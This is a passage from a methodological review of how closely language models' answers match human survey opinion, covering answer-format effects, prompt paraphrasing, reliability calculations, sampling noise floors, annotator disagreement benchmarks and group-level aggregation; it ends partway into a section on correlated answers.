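*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, August 2026) tested three small models on 158 questions about gender from OpinionQA, using three answer formats. In the closed format, the model picked a letter. In the rating format, it rated its agreement with a statement based on each option, on scales of 2 to 10 points. In the open format, it answered freely, and a larger model assigned each answer to an option. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon distance between the models' answers and the US public's, with 95% intervals.

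| Model | Closed | Ratings | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.408 (0.404–0.413) | 0.305 (0.302–0.308) | 0.508 (0.502–0.514) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.407 (0.402–0.413) | 0.220 (0.218–0.222) | 0.475 (0.467–0.483) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.495 (0.492–0.497) | 0.202 (0.200–0.203) | 0.548 (0.543–0.552) |

Gemma is the furthest from the public in the closed and open formats but the closest in the rating format. The intervals are far too narrow for chance variation between runs to explain this. However, they come from resampling the models' responses, so they only measure how much scores would vary if the same questions were run again. Scores could change more with different questions.

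Much of the reversal probably comes from how Merzlyakova and colleagues turn ratings into shares. They average the model's agreement with each option and rescale the averages to add up to 1. If a model's average agreement with four options is 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, its shares are 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, which is close to an even split. In the closed format, the same model might pick the first option every time. The public is usually closer to an even split than to unanimity, so the rating format can make a model look better without any change in what it favours. Merzlyakova and colleagues acknowledge that the lower distances partly reflect their method.

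The closed and open formats are easier to compare, since each response counts for one option in both. Gemma comes last in both, while Llama and Mistral tie in the closed format and Llama leads in the open one. The paper's strongest claim, that format can completely reverse a ranking, therefore depends on the ratings in this part of the study.

A second part, on stereotypes, has a clearer reversal. It used short stories followed by questions such as who is bad at maths, and half of the stories didn't contain the answer. On these, Mistral correctly answered "undetermined" 63.5% of the time in the closed format and 97.5% in the open one. Its stereotype score, which can run from −100 to 100, was 16.4 in the closed format and 1.4 in the open one, so it went from the most biased of the three models to the least. The order of the answer options also affected results in the closed format, where Mistral's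 accuracy was 82.9% with "undetermined" in one of the first positions tested and 51.9% in the worst order.

All three models are small, and Merzlyakova and colleagues present the results as evidence that format effects exist, not as an estimate of how strong those effects are in larger models.

### Paraphrases, added instructions and translation

Röttger and colleagues also gave two of their models the Political Compass Test with ten versions of the opening question, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and the same question with "view" instead of "opinion". On 23 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 agreed under one wording and disagreed under another. Mistral did so on 14. Each model's two most distant results were further apart on the compass than Joe Biden and Donald Trump were in 2020. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings, though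 how far left they appeared varied.

Added instructions can have larger effects. Khan and colleagues had models rate pairs of job application letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist versus collectivist. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three of six cultural dimensions, as did changing the model's role between hiring manager, job applicant and career coach. They consider the change of role trivial and think it should not affect the ratings. This is debatable, because an employer and a coach may look for different things in a letter. Changing the persona tests robustness only if we have reason to expect both personas to give the same answer.

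Nguyen and Ahmad tested the phrasing of a persona separately from its tone. They used ten phrasings, such as "an average human being" and "a typical person", each in a neutral, a friendly and a combative version. They converted the answers to positions on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which places countries along two dimensions of values. Changing the tone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.41 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5 3B by only 0.11. On average, the friendly and combative tones both moved models towards secular values and self-expression.

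Translating a prompt changes its language as well as its wording, and the language itself can affect a model's answers. If a model answers differently in Thai and English, the cause may be the language or a poor translation. Shankar and colleagues tried to rule out poor translation in their study of Asian opinion. They paid people, about 70% of them native speakers, to translate the survey questions, and gave several translators overlapping sets of questions to measure their agreement (a kappa of 0.82). They also translated some questions back into English by machine and compared them with the originals.

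The back-translations could also have been used to measure how much rewording alone changes the model's answers, by asking it both the original English question and the back-translated one. A difference between the English and Thai answers would then be evidence of an effect of language only if it were clearly larger than the difference between the answers to the two English versions.

### How many wordings a ranking needs

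Rewording a prompt can change every model's score by the same amount or change some scores more than others. Suppose model A scores 0.60 and model B scores 0.50 under one wording. If a paraphrase raises both scores by 0.10, A still leads. If it raises A's score by 0.10 and B's by 0.25, B leads by 0.75 to 0.70. Only the second kind of change can alter a ranking, so an analysis has to separate the two.

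Researchers can do this by testing every model with every wording, several times each. They then divide the variance of the scores into parts. V_M is the variance between the models' average scores. V_MW is the variance from wordings that affect some models more than others. V_E is random variation between repeated runs. With k wordings and r runs of each, the reliability of the comparison is

R = V_M / (V_M + V_MW/k + V_E/(k·r)).

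A reliability of 1 means that another sample of wordings would give the models the same relative scores, and 0 means that the differences are noise. If there are enough runs to ignore V_E, the number of wordings needed is

k = (R / (1 − R)) · (V_MW / V_M).

| V_MW compared with V_M | Wordings for R = 0.8 | Wordings for R = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 1 | 3 |
| Equal | 4 | 9 |
| Four times | 16 | 36 |
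| Nine times | 36 | 81 |

There is no standard number of paraphrases, because a few are enough to distinguish models that differ greatly, while similar models may require dozens. A researcher can run a pilot with about ten wordings, estimate the variances and work out how many more to add.

To compare two particular models, it is simpler to calculate the difference between their scores under each wording, which cancels out shifts common to both. If the differences have mean d and standard deviation s across wordings, telling the models apart with 95% confidence takes about (1.96 · s/d)² wordings. With d = 0.02 and s = 0.05, that is about 24.

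Nguyen and Ahmad calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question. They added the standard deviation across random seeds to the standard deviation across their 30 prompts, then divided the sum by the standard deviation between models. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 combinations, and the highest was 5.56. GPT-4o exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions.

A ratio above 1 is a good reason not to trust a result from a single prompt, but it doesn't mean that an average over 30 prompts is unreliable. The ratio also includes shifts that all the models share, such as the effect of a friendly tone, and these don't change how the models rank. If all the noise came from V_MW, you would need about four wordings to reach a reliability of 0.8 at a ratio of 1, and more than 120 at the worst ratio.

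Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, applied the full method to newer models and to a bigger change than paraphrasing. Hung measured the preferences of eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, about 15 outcomes for themselves, such as being shut down. The five measurement methods included forced choices, exchange rates and the models' predictions of their own choices. Of the variance that distinguished one model from another, 87.6% depended on the measurement method and only 12.4% held across methods. In simulated data where the measurement method had no effect, the method-dependent share would exceed 36.5% only one time in twenty. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about 38 measurement methods.

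These figures concern models' preferences about their own treatment, not public opinion. Results should vary less between paraphrases of one question than between whole methods. The main analysis covers only five of the eight models because the other three, including Claude, gave too few usable answers.

Adding questions doesn't make up for having few prompt wordings. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examines probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity. With one prompt template and one set of items, reliability was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited templates would raise it to 0.541. Surveys may behave differently, but if a template favours one model on every question, adding questions only measures that advantage more precisely.

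Averaging scores over paraphrases of a prompt is valid only if the paraphrases all measure the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires them to keep the task, the answer format and the scoring method constant. Adding paraphrases doesn't reduce the effect of these fixed choices. For example, a score averaged over 50 wordings of a forced-choice question still depends on the forced-choice format. The paper therefore recommends reporting separately how much the result changes when these choices are varied.

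### People react to wording too

Human answers also depend on how survey questions are worded and how the options are ordered. Röttger and colleagues cite research on question wording from as early as 1977. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, whose method of shuffling the options comes from survey research, note that people tend to favour the options they see first. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that a model has no views just because its answers change with the wording, since the same argument would apply to people.

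The resemblance is limited, however. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) tested nine models with changes in wording that are known to shift people's answers. The models mostly did not shift in the same way, especially those trained on human feedback. Models that did shift as people do also reacted to changes that don't significantly affect people. People also often use the midpoint of a scale to express neutrality, but the models tested by Merzlyakova and colleagues gave ratings on both sides of it even when a story contained no answer.

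Röttger and colleagues consider the instability of models "clearly much more extreme" than that of people. This may be right, but they didn't test their ten paraphrases on people, so the comparison relies on older studies of other questions. Some individual reactions to a phrase also cancel out when a thousand people answer a survey, whereas one model answering a thousand times can repeat the same reaction each time.

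The reference data also depends on wording, because the survey percentages come from one version of each question and people might have answered a paraphrase differently. If so, even a model that matched the public perfectly under every wording would show some distance from the published figures when the evaluator reworded the question. The original wording is therefore the fairest for measuring that distance, while paraphrases are better for testing how stable it is.

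### Unstable views or poor surveys

Researchers disagree about what this sensitivity means. Khan and colleagues argue that model outputs largely reflect how researchers elicit them, not stable preferences. Röttger and colleagues take a middle position. On some propositions, the models they tested gave the same answer however the question was asked, while on others the answers resembled draws from a range of opinions. They recommend that researchers make claims about specific settings instead of general claims about a model's values.

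Others think that models have stable leanings and that questionnaires measure them badly. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* describes earlier work that derived preferences from many choices between pairs of outcomes. These preferences were highly coherent, more so in larger models, and survived paraphrasing, new option labels and translation into seven languages. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test on the grounds that models lean in the same political direction across different tests. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), wording moderately affected the values models reported but hardly affected their choices in decision tasks.

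The two sides partly rely on different kinds of stability. A preference that survives paraphrasing isn't random noise within one format, but it may not appear in another. GPT-4o's ranking of countries could be perfectly repeatable in forced choices and still disappear whenever a neutral option was available.

Hung's results count against the idea that models have stable views and surveys are just noisy. If that were true, different formats should converge once researchers average out order and wording within each, but the methods still disagreed by much more than chance would explain. The methods may have measured different things, though. Someone can prefer one job to another and still accept a smaller pay cut to keep the preferred one, so a disagreement between a choice and an exchange rate doesn't prove that no preference exists. A better test would ask the same question in each answer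 format and average over many orders and wordings within each.

For now, the evidence supports broad claims better than precise ones. Every model that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on their map fell in the half associated with self-expression, but changing the tone of the prompt could move a model as far as the distance between countries. It is reasonable to conclude from such data that a model leans towards self-expression, but not that it is closer to Sweden than to Germany.

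Distributional pluralism requires the proportions of a model's answers to be stable, but the model doesn't need to hold one view. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) separates the spread of a model's answers under a fixed prompt from the changes caused by language, phrasing and answer format. A model that says yes 55% of the time under every wording has a wide spread and no sensitivity to the prompt. One that always says yes under half of the wordings and always says no under the rest has nearly the same average, but the answer each user gets depends on how they worded the question.

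## Disagreement and sampling error in the human data

A model's distance from a survey measures the model's error only if the survey percentages are right. Those percentages come from a limited number of people, some of whom misread the question or clicked without thinking. Even a perfect model would therefore differ somewhat from the survey. Surveying more people would reduce the sampling error but not the error from careless answers.

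### Four reasons for different answers

People may label the same text differently because they hold different views. One reader finds a joke about immigrants offensive, another doesn't, and each would give the same answer again next month. A pluralistic model should reflect this kind of variation.

Annotators sometimes disagree because the item is ambiguous. In an example from *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), four people rated whether "Have you seen an alien craft?" means the same as "Have you ever seen an alien?" on a scale from −5 to 5. They gave −1, −3, 5 and 4. They may only have disagreed about how strictly to take "the same", in which case clearer instructions would remove much of the difference.

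Careless answers can make it look as if some people hold views that nobody holds. Suppose 70% of people hold one view on a four-option question and 30% hold another, but a tenth of the respondents click at random. The survey will show about 65.5%, 29.5%, 2.5% and 2.5%. A model that matched real opinion exactly would have a total variation distance of 0.05 from these figures, and surveying more people would not remove this error.

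People also answer the same question differently at different times. If 60% of respondents say yes, 60% of the public may always say yes, or everyone may be undecided and say yes 60% of the time. A single survey can't distinguish these cases, but asking the same people again can. People with fixed views would all repeat their answers, while undecided people would do so only 52% of the time. The difference matters for Overton pluralism because an undecided public has no opposing camps for an answer to represent.

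Asking annotators to explain their labels helps to identify mistakes. For VariErr NLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and wrote 1,933 explanations. They then judged whether each combination of label and explanation was valid. A label is probably a mistake if the annotator who gave it later rejects it, and probably a legitimate reading if that annotator and others still accept it. On a moral question, however, other annotators might reject an explanation because they disagree with it, so the original annotator's second judgement would be the better guide.

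### What a majority label removes

Many datasets keep only the label that most annotators chose. This removes careless answers fairly well, because a few random clicks rarely win a vote, but it also removes views that a minority sincerely holds. If 30% of annotators find jokes about a certain religion offensive, the dataset will label every one of those jokes inoffensive, and a model can score 100% without ever expressing the minority's view.

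A soft label keeps the share of each answer, here 30% "offensive" and 70% "not offensive", but doesn't record who gave which answer. If one joke offends only older readers and another offends only younger ones, both can have a soft label of 50/50.

In annotator-level prediction, a system predicts how each annotator would label each item, so it can learn that the people who object to one joke also object to another. Averaging the predictions for an item produces a soft label, but a soft label alone doesn't show how each person answered. The drawback is that the system needs several earlier answers from each person.

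### The Learning With Disagreements task

Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi) is a shared task, a competition in which teams test their systems on the same data. The 2025 edition scored both soft labels and individual predictions on four datasets.

| Dataset | Labels | Items | Annotators | Average labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 872 | 4.5 |
| Irony, in nine languages | yes or no | 18,778 | 506 | 5.0 |
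| Paraphrase | −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Inference (VariErr NLI) | follows, contradicts or neither | 500 | 4 | 3.9 |

To score soft labels, the organisers used the Wasserstein distance on the two rating scales and the Manhattan distance on the other datasets. The Manhattan distance is the sum of the absolute differences between shares, which is twice the total variation distance. To score individual predictions, they used the error rate where the labels have no order. On the rating scales, they divided the average gap between predicted and actual ratings by the range of the scale.

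Fifteen teams submitted predictions. The table compares the three best teams overall with a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer. Lower scores are better.

| Task and dataset | Opt-ICL | DeMeVa | twinhter | Most frequent answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels, sarcasm | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.835 | 1.170 |
| Soft labels, irony | 0.422 | 0.469 | 0.447 | 0.518 |
| Soft labels, paraphrase | 1.200 | 1.120 | 0.983 | 3.231 |
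| Soft labels, inference | 0.449 | 0.382 | 0.233 | 0.595 |
| Individuals, sarcasm | 0.156 | 0.172 | 0.228 | 0.239 |
| Individuals, irony | 0.289 | 0.300 | 0.319 | 0.316 |
| Individuals, paraphrase | 0.119 | 0.134 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Individuals, inference | 0.270 | 0.228 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

On the paraphrase data, twinhter missed a person's rating by an average of 0.8 points on the scale from −5 to 5, while the baseline missed by 3.6. On irony, Opt-ICL got 28.9% of individual labels wrong and the baseline got 31.6% wrong, and no other team did significantly better than the baseline. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of irony annotators made the task harder, but the average irony annotator supplied 186 labels, which is a fair amount to learn from. Another possible reason is that the paraphrase and inference annotators had to explain their labels. All three teams used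 those explanations, which can come close to stating the label.

People's earlier answers seem to describe them better than their demographics do. The Opt-ICL team found that including examples of an annotator's past labels brought large gains, while demographics made almost no difference. The McMaster team did gain from including nationality and ethnicity, but it used a smaller model.

All three top teams produced their soft labels by predicting each annotator's answer and combining the predictions. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* that this method gave competitive results. It may work so well because a soft label from four or five people depends heavily on who they are. All the annotators in the test data also appear in the training data, so a team could do well by learning how these individuals answer, without being able to estimate what a wider population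 thinks.

The task doesn't separate mistakes from real disagreement either. It uses only the first round of VariErr NLI, before the annotators checked one another's explanations, so a system gets credit for correctly predicting an annotator's mistake.

The choice of metric also matters here. LeWiDi's organisers dropped their earlier measure, cross-entropy, because research had shown that it behaves counterintuitively. EXIST (2026), a shared task on detecting sexism in social networks, still lists it alongside another score for soft labels. On one EXIST leaderboard, the top-ranked system has a cross-entropy of 1.23, although the next three have better values of 0.78 to 0.84.

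LeWiDi doesn't seem to have had a 2026 edition. The 2025 task accompanied a workshop on perspectivist language research. The programme of NLPerspectives' *5th Workshop on Perspectivist Approaches to NLP* (2026), which followed in May, includes posters, a panel and a participatory session but no shared task.

### The noise floor

The noise floor is the distance that a perfect model would still show because the human data are a finite sample. Wu and Bodhwani make the underlying point that the human distribution is an estimate, not a known quantity. For total variation distance and n respondents, the normal approximation gives

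Noise floor ≈ ½ · √(2/π) · Σ √(P(y)(1 − P(y)) / n), summed over the options y,

where P(y) is the true share of people who would choose option y. For true shares of (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), the results are:

| Respondents | Expected distance of a perfect model |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.120 |
| 60 | 0.085 |
| 100 | 0.066 |
| 300 | 0.038 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 |

Halving the sampling-error floor requires four times as many respondents. The floor of 0.120 for 30 respondents is close to the 0.115 that Meister and colleagues measured for 30 random draws.

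In their book data, the floor rises quickly for subgroups. Each of 346 people rated 26 of 235 books, or about 38 ratings per book. If half of those ratings came from Democrats, a perfect model of Democrats would still be about 0.15 away from the data, assuming shares like those in the example. The lowest average distance for any model across their three datasets was 0.226.

The floor is even higher in LeWiDi's irony data, which has about five labels per item. If half of all readers would call a reply ironic, a model that predicted exactly 50% would have an average Manhattan distance of 0.375 from the labels of five random readers. If the true share were 30% or 10%, a model that predicted it exactly would have an average distance of about 0.35 or 0.24, respectively. Opt-ICL's winning score was 0.422, so much of its error may be sampling noise. A system can get below this floor only by predicting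 how the five readers differ from readers in general, which again favours systems that have information about the annotators.

### When two models are too close to call

Suppose 55% of the public would say yes to a question. Model C says yes 50% of the time and model D 58%, so D is closer by 0.02. With 100 respondents, the noise floor is 0.04, twice the gap between the models, and C will appear closer in about 42% of surveys. With 1,000 respondents, the floor falls to 0.013, but C will still appear closer in about 26% of surveys. On a single question, a gap smaller than the floor is almost no evidence of which model is better, and a slightly larger gap is still weak evidence.

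Averaging over many questions makes the comparison more reliable, but it doesn't lower the floor. Distances can't be negative, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. With 100 respondents per question, a perfect model would still have an average distance of about 0.066 over a thousand questions like the one in the table. Since the floor affects both models, a small gap between their averages can still reflect a real difference.

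Subtracting the floor from every score would be wrong, because noise adds more to an accurate model's distance than to an inaccurate model's. If the public divides evenly on a yes-or-no question and 100 people answer it, a perfect model has an expected distance of 0.040. A model that is off by 0.1 has an expected distance of 0.101, hardly more than its true error. The expected gap between the two models is 0.061 instead of 0.1, so noisy human data make good and bad models look more alike.

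A bootstrap shows whether a gap would survive with a different sample of people:

1. Draw as many respondents as the survey had, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep each person's answers together.
2. Recalculate the human shares, both models' scores and the difference between the scores.
3. Repeat this about 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

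If the range for the difference between two models' scores includes zero, the data don't show which model is closer to the human responses. Separate intervals for each model are less informative, because the scores share sampling error, much of which cancels in the difference, but they can still prevent overconfidence. Meister and colleagues report 0.226 ± 0.006 for Opus and 0.229 ± 0.006 for GPT-4 when the models stated percentages, so Opus's first place is weak evidence that it outperformed GPT-4.

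Resampling questions in a bootstrap shows how much a result depends on the choice of questions, while resampling respondents shows how much it depends on who took the survey. If a sample happens to include too many Republicans, it will be off in the same direction on many political questions, and a bootstrap over questions alone may miss this error.

A split-half comparison estimates the floor without the true shares by dividing the respondents into two random halves, measuring the distance between the halves, and averaging over many splits. Each half has only half the respondents and both contain noise, so the result is about twice the floor for the full sample. With 100 respondents and the shares above, the halves would be about 0.13 apart, giving an estimated floor of about 0.066.

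Researchers can also treat one half of the respondents as a model and score it against the other half. A model may beat this human baseline without special insight, because the baseline contains sampling error too. A perfect model scored against 50 people has an expected distance of 0.093, while another 50 people have an expected distance of 0.13. Neither method can detect an error that both halves share, such as a badly worded question.

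LeWiDi's organisers compared teams' results item by item and gave the same rank to teams whose scores did not differ significantly. On the paraphrase data, soft-label scores of 0.983, 1.120 and 1.200 tied for first place. On the much larger irony dataset, a score of 0.439 was significantly worse than 0.422 and ranked lower.

### Three raters for a viewpoint

Coverage has a similar problem. In OvertonBench, where each viewpoint is a cluster of people who voted alike, about 60 participants rated the answers to each question, so coverage of a view that 5% of them hold depends on about three raters. Suppose these three rate an answer 5, 4 and 3. The mean is 4, so the answer covers their view. If the third person gives a 2 instead, the mean falls to 3.67 and the answer no longer covers it. On a question with six viewpoints, that single rating changes coverage by 0.17. In a cluster of 37 people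 (about 61% of the participants), the same change would move the mean by less than 0.03.

Small clusters also make it more likely that an answer that falls just short of the cutoff will be counted as covering a view. Suppose that, of all the people who hold a view, 30% would rate an answer 5, 35% would rate it 4, 20% would rate it 3 and 15% would rate it 2. The true mean is 3.8, below the cutoff of 4, so the answer shouldn't count as covering the view. It would still count by chance about 13% of the time with 37 raters, about 50% with three raters and 65% with one.

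Questions other than the carbon one also have one-person clusters. On the question about Russia as an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick each covered four of the eight viewpoints, for a coverage of 0.50. The published weights imply that only four of the 59 participants held the viewpoints Claude covered, while 51 held those Llama covered. On the question about firing government workers, the algorithm found 19 viewpoints. Four of them account for 38 of the 59 participants, which leaves 21 people for the other 15 viewpoints, so at least nine of those have only one person each.

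Poole-Dayan and colleagues defend their method with two checks. One concerns the quality of the clusters. Besides the approval rates within and across clusters, they report an average silhouette score of 0.38, which they describe as moderate separation. The score is 1 for perfectly separate clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. These figures support the larger clusters but provide little evidence about the smallest, because the approval rate within clusters leaves out one-person clusters, which have no other members to agree with.

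The other check was to lower the coverage threshold from 4 to 3.6 in steps of 0.1. Rankings were more stable within the political questions (median Kendall's tau 0.84) and within the PRISM questions (0.93) than across all 60 questions (0.64). But lowering the threshold can hardly affect the smallest clusters. A cluster with one or two raters can't have a mean between 3.6 and 4, because a single rating is a whole number and the mean of two is a multiple of 0.5. With three raters, only the 3.6 threshold makes a difference, because the next mean below 4 is 3.67. The rankings could therefore look stable even if many verdicts depended on one or two people.

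The benchmark's confidence intervals, which come from resampling questions, reflect much of this randomness because chance errors in the ratings for one question are mostly unrelated to those for another. This helps explain why so few differences between models are significant. To get 30 raters for a view held by 5% of people, a study would need 600 participants per question. With 60 questions and three per person, that is 12,000 people, about ten times as many as took part. An easier step would be to publish a second score that excludes viewpoints with fewer than five raters.

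### Survey weights

Even a large survey can be biased if it underrepresents some groups. Suppose people under 40 make up 40% of a population but only 200 of a survey's 1,000 respondents. If 70% of them support a policy and 40% of older people do, true support is 52%, but the raw survey gives 46%. A model that predicted true support exactly would differ from the survey by 6 percentage points, and recruiting more respondents in the same way wouldn't correct the bias.

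Survey weights correct this by counting each younger respondent as 2 people and each older one as 0.75. The price is some precision, which the effective sample size measures:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

where wᵢ is the weight of respondent i. Here it is 800, so the weighted survey is about as precise as a balanced one with 800 people. The noise floor for the earlier four-option question would rise only from 0.021 to 0.023, a small price for removing an error of 0.06.

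Weighting can't correct for groups that a survey never reached. PRISM, for example, includes only people who speak English. A balanced sample can also become unbalanced when researchers divide it among questions. OvertonBench's participants as a whole match the census, but each answered only three questions. By chance, a group that makes up 30% of the full sample could easily make up anywhere from 18% to 42% of the participants on one question.

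### Small groups and partial pooling

Czolgowski and Iyasele divided respondents from three countries by sex, age and education, and dropped any group with fewer than ten people. This removed nine of the 72 groups, seven of them American. Dropping small groups avoids the noisiest figures, but it means nobody checks how well a model represents those groups.

Ten people are still very few for a question with ten options. If a group's true answers were spread evenly over the scale, a perfect model would have a normalised Wasserstein distance of about 0.11 with ten respondents and 0.02 with 300. The researchers' bootstrap intervals were about 0.30 wide for the smallest groups and under 0.05 for the largest. To find the five groups each model represented worst, they ranked groups by the lower end of this interval, so that a small group wouldn't top the list just because of a few unusual respondents.

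The resampling covered only the people, so the model's 100 answers per group were treated as exact. If a perfect model drew 100 answers from an evenly spread distribution, sampling alone would put them about 0.03 away from it. For the largest groups, the model's answers could therefore add more noise than the human data.

Partial pooling makes the estimate for a small group steadier by moving it towards the overall result:

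Pooled share = λ · (group's share) + (1 − λ) · (overall share), with λ = B / (B + V).

B is the variance of the true shares across groups, and V is the sampling variance of the group's observed share. Suppose 70% of a group's respondents say yes, compared with 50% overall, and groups' true shares typically differ from the overall share by about 10 percentage points. With 20 respondents in the group, λ is about 0.44 and the pooled estimate is 59%. With 500 respondents, λ is about 0.95 and the estimate is 69%.

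Pooling usually reduces the average error across groups, but it can hide a small group that really is different. It also favours models that ignore group differences. A model that gives every group the overall answer of 50% is 0.20 away from the small group's raw share but only 0.09 away from its pooled share. To test whether a model preserves group differences, it is better to compare it with the raw answers and report a wide interval.

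### Old surveys

Opinions change after a survey ends. Czolgowski and Iyasele published their results in September 2026 using World Values Survey data from 2017 to 2022. If support for a policy has since risen from 50% to 56%, a model that reports current opinion perfectly differs from the survey result by 0.06. With 1,000 respondents and two options, that is almost five times the noise floor, and bootstrapping the old data can't reveal the change in opinion.

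When a model has to estimate percentages, stating the survey year in the prompt makes the comparison fairer because it specifies which year's opinion to estimate. It doesn't help support a claim that the model represents people today. For that, researchers need new answers to at least some of the questions, to measure how far opinion has moved and leave out the questions on which it has changed most.

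## Averaging over questions and groups

A model can match a population's overall answers exactly and still be badly wrong about every group in it. Averaging over questions can also mislead, because the choice of topics can determine which model ranks first.

### Errors that cancel between groups

Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equally large groups answering a question with two options, A and B. The model gets the groups the wrong way round:

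| | First group | Second group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who choose A | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Model's answers that are A | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Total variation distance | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The model is 60 percentage points too low for the first group and 60 too high for the second. If a researcher pools the answers before measuring the distance, these errors cancel and the distance is 0. If the researcher instead measures the distance for each group and then averages, the result is 0.6.

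Pooling first can never give the larger number. If w_g is group g's share of the population, P_g its answers and Q_g the model's answers for it, then

TV(Σ w_g · P_g, Σ w_g · Q_g) ≤ Σ w_g · TV(P_g, Q_g).

The same holds for the Wasserstein distance and the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If the distance for the whole population is large, the model must therefore misrepresent at least one group, but it can also misrepresent groups when that distance is small. Someone could still use the model in the table to forecast a city-wide vote, but a campaign that used it to decide which group to persuade would pick the wrong one.

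Scores for separate groups can also hide errors if the groups are broad. Suppose 80% of young men and older women support a policy, but only 20% of young women and older men do, and all four groups are the same size. Support is then 50% among men, women, younger people and older people. A model that answers 50% for everybody has a distance of zero for each of these broad groups and 0.3 for each combination of age and sex. Real opinions rarely split this evenly, but Wu and Bodhwani point out more generally that success on age and gender separately does not show success on their combinations.

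### Three rules, three winners

Once each group has its own score, a researcher can average over respondents, average over groups, or report the worst-served group. Suppose a survey has 700 respondents in group 1, 200 in group 2 and 100 in group 3, and three models have these distances from the groups' answers:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Group 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
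| Group 3 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Average over respondents | **0.17** | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Average over groups | 0.27 | **0.23** | 0.25 |
| Worst group | 0.40 | 0.35 | **0.25** |

Each rule picks a different model. The average over respondents supports a claim about the typical person, here that model A's expected error on a randomly chosen respondent's group is 0.17. If the survey reached some groups more easily than others, the weights should be the groups' shares of the population. The average can be low even when a model does very badly on a small group, as model A does on group 3.

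Averaging over groups supports a claim about the typical group on the researcher's list, so the result depends on how the researcher draws up that list. If the researcher splits group 1 into two groups of 350 people each and the distances stay the same, model A's average falls to 0.225 and model B's rises to 0.238. Model A now leads, although no answer has changed. Averaging over groups therefore suits comparisons of countries, which exist independently of the study, better than comparisons of demographic groups, which a researcher can always divide further.

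The worst group's score supports the claim that the model misses no tested group by more than a stated amount, but it doesn't support claims about untested groups. The worst-scoring group also tends to be small, and small groups' distances contain the most sampling error, so the score needs an interval and the number of respondents next to it.

### Different questions, different leaders

In OvertonBench, where people rate how well an answer represents their view, the order of the models changes between the 15 political questions and the 45 from PRISM. These are Poole-Dayan and colleagues' scores, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions:

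| Model | Political | PRISM | Political, weighted | PRISM, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.358 | 0.395 | 0.540 | 0.468 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.309 | 0.433 | 0.249 | 0.504 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.289 | 0.433 | 0.397 | 0.560 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.282 | 0.367 | 0.250 | 0.488 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.268 | 0.442 | 0.375 | 0.531 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.261 | 0.427 | 0.316 | 0.540 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.226 | 0.445 | 0.177 | 0.530 |
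| DeepSeek V3 | 0.219 | 0.492 | 0.269 | 0.617 |

On the weighted score, which counts each viewpoint by the share of people who hold it, o4-mini ranks first on the political questions and last on the PRISM questions. DeepSeek V3 leads on the PRISM questions under both scores but has the lowest unweighted score on the political ones. Without the adjustment for difficulty, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is lower there, at 0.207 against DeepSeek V3's 0.240. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between the political and PRISM questions, calculated from the table, is about −0.65 for the unweighted scores and 0.07 for the weighted ones. Eight models are too few to show that doing well on one set goes with doing badly on the other, but the political ranking clearly doesn't predict the PRISM one.

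Chance could explain some of this. Under both scores, o4-mini is significantly above the average model on the political questions and significantly below it on the PRISM questions. Three of these four results only just pass the usual significance threshold, and they are among many such tests in the paper. The fourth, o4-mini's weighted political score, passes it easily (p = 0.00012).

DeepSeek V3 leads overall largely because PRISM supplies three-quarters of the questions. If PRISM and the political questions counted equally, o4-mini would have the highest weighted score, at 0.504, and DeepSeek V3 would be fourth, at 0.443. On the published figures, DeepSeek V3 leads as long as political questions make up less than about 31% of the benchmark (they currently make up 25%). Llama 3.3 leads from there to about 39%, and o4-mini leads above that. The benchmark's confidence intervals don't account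 for the choice of weighting, because they come from resampling the same pool of questions.

The ranking also varies by question within the political set. On cutting police budgets, o4-mini covered 71% of the viewpoints and Llama 3.3 covered 24%. On free speech, o4-mini covered 19% and Llama 3.3 covered 50%. Two of the 15 questions, on carbon emissions and gun control, account for about two-thirds of o4-mini's lead over Llama 3.3 on the weighted political score.

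Poole-Dayan and colleagues conclude that Overton pluralism is not a single capability and that no model is best in every domain. The data support this and also make the overall ranking hard to use. Someone building a tool for political questions should look at the political column, and someone who wants one figure for everyday use needs one based on a mix of questions like those people actually ask.

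### How answers go together

Scoring each question separately can hide the same kind of error as pooling groups. Suppose a survey asks people whether they support a higher minimum wage and whether they support a cap on rents:

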